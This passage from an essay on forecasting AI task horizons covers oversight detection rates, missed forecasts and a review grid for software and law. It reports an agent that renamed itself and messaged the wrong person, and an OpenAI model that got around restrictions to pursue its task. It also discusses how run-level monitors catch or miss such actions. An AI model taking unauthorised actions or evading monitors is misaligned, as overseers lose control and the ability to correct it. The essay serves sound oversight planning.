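| Jobs as long as the horizon, checked by test | 17% | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Jobs as long as the horizon, checked by reading | 17% | 17% | 38% | 44% |

If the company can tolerate a wrong share of 25%, oversight fails in the last row when jobs reach 9.6 hours, about five months from now. In the other two rows, oversight never fails, and with four-hour jobs it improves. All three rows use the same capability forecast.

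Data on the length of tasks people delegate to AI are poor. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates what share of working hours goes into tasks above a given length, using METR's tasks and the 1,320 in GDPval. Counting hours instead of tasks gives long tasks more weight. If someone does nine one-hour tasks and one 40-hour task, the long one is a tenth of the tasks but 82% of the hours. Neither dataset records which tasks people hand to AI, and people may delegate longer ones as they come to trust it.

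The detection rate may also change. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) interviewed 25 experts and identified more than 20 ways current oversight methods could get worse. According to AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, some of this decline could go unnoticed because nobody routinely tracks many of the properties these methods rely on. Planners can therefore find a published trend for AI capabilities but not for the detection rate.

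### Two years within one subject

Greenblatt's estimates, which come from his own trials and judgment, imply a 40- to 60-fold spread of horizons within software. METR's 2025 comparison of nine benchmarks found a 40- to 100-fold gap between computer use and the group that contains software and reasoning. At a doubling time of four months, the two are about equally large:

| Comparison | Ratio of horizons | Doublings | Months |
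|---|---|---|---|
| Within software: cheap-to-check work with few new ideas, against random internal tasks at AI companies | 40 to 60 | 5.3 to 5.9 | 21 to 24 |
| Between subjects: software and reasoning, against computer use | 40 to 100 | 5.3 to 6.6 | 21 to 27 |

A single date for "software" can hide a difference of about two years. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 with a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks. A forecaster who extrapolated from that at four months per doubling would have expected week-long software jobs in September 2026. Under Greenblatt's ratios, that date becomes around April 2025 for the easy-to-check work and between January and March 2027 for the internal tasks. The April 2025 date is the least reliable because it assumes the gap was already 20-fold. Greenblatt thinks horizons on this work have been growing faster than exponentially, so the gap was probably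 smaller then and the true date later.

Both ratios are uncertain. The software ratio is the product of two of Greenblatt's guesses, and he thought the larger one could be well over 100 instead of 20. At 100, the spread would be 31 to 33 months. If the gap were only fourfold, as he once expected, the spread would be 12 to 14 months.

The estimate of the gap in computer use dates from March 2025. METR had very few benchmarks for subjects with short horizons, so it couldn't tell whether those subjects would catch up or stagnate. In November 2026, *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* still cited the same 40- to 100-fold figure, although 20 months of progress could have changed it a lot. Nearly all the benchmark tasks were also easy to score, so METR's comparison provides little evidence about how subjects compare on work that is hard to check.

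The two ratios measure slightly different things. The first compares opposite ends of one subject, while the second compares typical results for whole subjects. Dividing a subject into more kinds of task tends to widen the gap between its extremes, so two similar ratios don't prove that the kind of task matters as much as the subject. Both effects could also apply at once. If computer use has a spread like software's, its hardest jobs could be several years behind the easiest software jobs.

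Converting ratios into months adds another error, because it assumes that each doubling takes equally long. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks hardly get more difficult for AI between 2 and 30 minutes. METR estimated computer-use horizons at between half a minute and five minutes in early 2025. If difficulty is equally flat for computer-use tasks, models could have gone from a few minutes to half an hour much faster than the usual rate suggests. The software spread also reaches 240 hours, far beyond the 16 hours that METR's tasks could reliably measure.

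### Three forecasts that missed

Greenblatt's software forecast was wrong even though he had divided the work by kind of task. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from late 2025, he extended METR's trend to a 50% horizon of 16 hours at the end of 2026, and halved METR's figures to estimate horizons on AI companies' internal engineering. He expected horizons about four times METR's for easy-to-check work that needs few new ideas, but by April 2026 he put the ratio at about 20.

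That was a fivefold error, or about nine months at four months per doubling. A forecaster who used METR's figure for all software would have been off by a factor of 20, or about 17 months, on the same work. If Greenblatt's later estimate is right, dividing software by kind of task nearly halved the error in months.

He explained in the April post for Redwood Research that new models had exceeded his expectations and that he hadn't properly allowed for easy checking helping twice, once in training and again while the AI works. He had chosen a useful feature but underestimated its effect. Partly because of this surprise, he raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%.

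A forecast can also be wrong when it uses the same unit as the data. In January 2026, Cotra predicted what the 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would be at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and she gave a 20% chance of more than about 40. The following month, of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. Because progress had been faster than she expected, Cotra raised her guess to over 100 hours, though she doubted that METR could build enough long tasks to measure it.

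AISI's cyber trend failed in much the same way. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* covers narrow tasks in which models find and exploit security weaknesses in self-contained systems. In November 2025, AISI estimated that horizons on these tasks doubled every eight months. In February 2026, it revised the figure for the 80% horizon to 4.7 months. Over a year, a horizon grows 2.8-fold at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI states that its fitted curve isn't a prediction, so anyone who used it as one made the error.

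Sorting these tasks by checkability would probably not have helped, because they were already similar. The more serious problem was that the suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest took 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so the suite can't be used to measure how far beyond the trend the model is. AISI had checked that the trend didn't depend on any one model, and leaving one out only moved the 4.7-month figure to between 4.1 and 5.0, but the next two models still broke the trend.

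A less subject-specific forecast might have been more accurate. By July 2025, METR had reported doublings about every four months on its software tasks. Anyone who applied that rate to cyber in November would have expected eightfold growth in a year instead of threefold. This is one case, and easy to pick in hindsight, but it shows that a trend from a neighbouring subject with more data can be more useful than the subject's own trend.

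A single date for "cyber" would still be too coarse. In AISI's simulated attacks on whole networks, which take many connected steps, Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts on one network and three of ten on the other. Both networks were small and undefended, and AISI says its results don't show how models would do against defended ones.

### Where the subject is the right unit

People who defend against misuse need forecasts by subject. A hospital's security team has to know when AI will be able to break into networks, and a date for long tasks that are easy to check would be no use to it. Forecasts of when AI will gain a capability are also more informative about attacks than about oversight. An attacker can often see whether an attempt worked and try again if it didn't, so a failure may set the attacker back very little, whereas a company that approves its own AI's work may not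 learn of a failure for months.

Government testing is also divided by subject. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers more than 30 leading systems and treats cyber, chemistry and biology as separate domains. This makes sense partly because each domain needs its own specialists to write the tests and to show what a skilled person can do.

Regulators also work by sector. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023) lists ways for them to learn about new risks in their own field, such as inspections, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. A medical regulator will hear about drug errors that a financial one never sees. But the institute expects regulating by sector to become inefficient when many sectors rely on the same general models, since each regulator would have to assess them separately. If a weakness appears in long tasks of every kind, several regulators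 could each see a few incidents without realizing they are related.

Differences in training are another reason to keep subject area in forecasts. Greenblatt thinks AI's judgment currently transfers poorly between subjects and improves slowly where developers do little reinforcement learning. If he is right, AI's performance may differ most between subjects on work that is hard to check, because good judgment matters most when no test can reveal a bad decision. A planner who has seen good results on hard-to-check software work should then be cautious about expecting the same in law.

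### A planning grid

Planners can keep the subject and still divide the work within it by length and checkability. This grid does so for software and law:

| Kind of work | Software | Law | Suitable review |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Short, cheap to check** | Speed up a function that has a full test suite | Confirm that quotations match the judgments they cite | Run the check, and read a random sample |
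| **Short, expensive to check** | Decide whether simpler code is worth a slower page | Advise whether a contract clause is enforceable | A specialist reads all of it and asks the AI what may be wrong |
| **Long, cheap to check** | Rebuild a program against tests | List the renewal dates in 5,000 contracts | Use hidden tests or a random sample at the end, with brief looks along the way |
| **Long, expensive to check** | Design and build a new system | Prepare a major lawsuit | Specialists approve the work in parts, and approve any action that is hard to undo before the AI takes it |

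"Short" here means short enough for the available reviewer to read in full. The limit was eight hours in the earlier example, but it may be much lower for legal work if the reviewer has to look up every case.

When work is short but takes a lot of effort to check, the reviewer first has to know what counts as acceptable. *Why Software Automation Is Hard* points out that employees often learn unwritten requirements, such as speed and accessibility, on the job. An AI may never have been given these requirements. A reviewer who lists them before she reads the work is less likely to accept whatever trade-off the AI made.

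Sampling suits long work made up of many similar parts. If a lawyer checks a random 300 of the 5,000 renewal dates and finds no mistakes, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% are wrong. That could still leave almost 50 wrong dates. If one missed renewal would be very costly, the company needs a second method, such as having another system extract the dates and checking every date where the two results differ.

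Check-ins during a long task can be very short. Greenblatt expects that 15 minutes of human advice per day would help an AI a lot on a big software project, because the AI's mistakes are often obvious even to someone who knows few of the details. He also found that AIs weren't especially good at using advice, so the reviewer should check that the AI followed it.

For long work that is hard to check, counting steps is a poor way to choose when to review. The agent that renamed itself "Alex Turner" took 98 actions in 22 minutes, but Wang and colleagues point out that only two of them, the new name and the message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the run. Requiring human approval for those two actions could have stopped the failure, while reviewing every twentieth action might have missed both.

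The grid also adds work, because the company has to measure how well review works in each of its eight combinations of subject and kind of work. Suppose it plants 30 errors in each combination, 240 in total, and reviewers catch 24 of the 30 in one combination. The measured detection rate there is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 90%. A third subject would need 120 more planted errors. A small company may have to combine the subjects at first and separate them only where the results clearly differ.

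Once it has these rates, the company can base its rules on them instead of on a forecast date. If it delegates jobs that the AI gets right half the time and wants no more than 10% of accepted work to be wrong, reviewers must catch at least 89% of the errors. If they catch fewer, the company can delegate shorter jobs, improve the check or assign more reviewers. It should measure the rates again whenever it adopts a new model, since the new model's mistakes may be harder to find.

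### How OpenAI planned around length

OpenAI has already changed its safeguards because of how long one of its models worked. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) described the limited internal use of a general-purpose model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model sometimes got around restrictions to pursue its task, which OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed. Earlier models tended to stop when they met an obstacle, but this one often kept trying. Each step could also look acceptable when the whole sequence was not.

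OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It argues that tests should resemble real use in length as well as content. It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long runs and made those runs easier for users to inspect. A new monitor checks the whole run instead of each action separately, and can pause the work until the user has looked at it. OpenAI then restored limited access.

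None of these changes depends on whether the model is doing mathematics or programming, so they are an example of planning by length. But length here meant how long the model ran, not how long a person would need for the task, and the failures were mainly unauthorised actions. A monitor that stops those actions may not catch a wrong proof.

OpenAI gives limited evidence that the safeguards work. It replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved before, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the missed actions to be of low severity. It gave no detection rate, and replaying known failures is a weak test of how well the monitor will catch new ones.

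The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since been trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Such interruptions are harder to avoid in longer runs. A monitor with a 1% chance of a false alarm each hour will needlessly interrupt about 8% of eight-hour runs and 63% of 100-hour runs. Users who get used to false alarms may dismiss real ones, so a monitor for long runs needs a much lower false alarm rate per hour than one for short runs.
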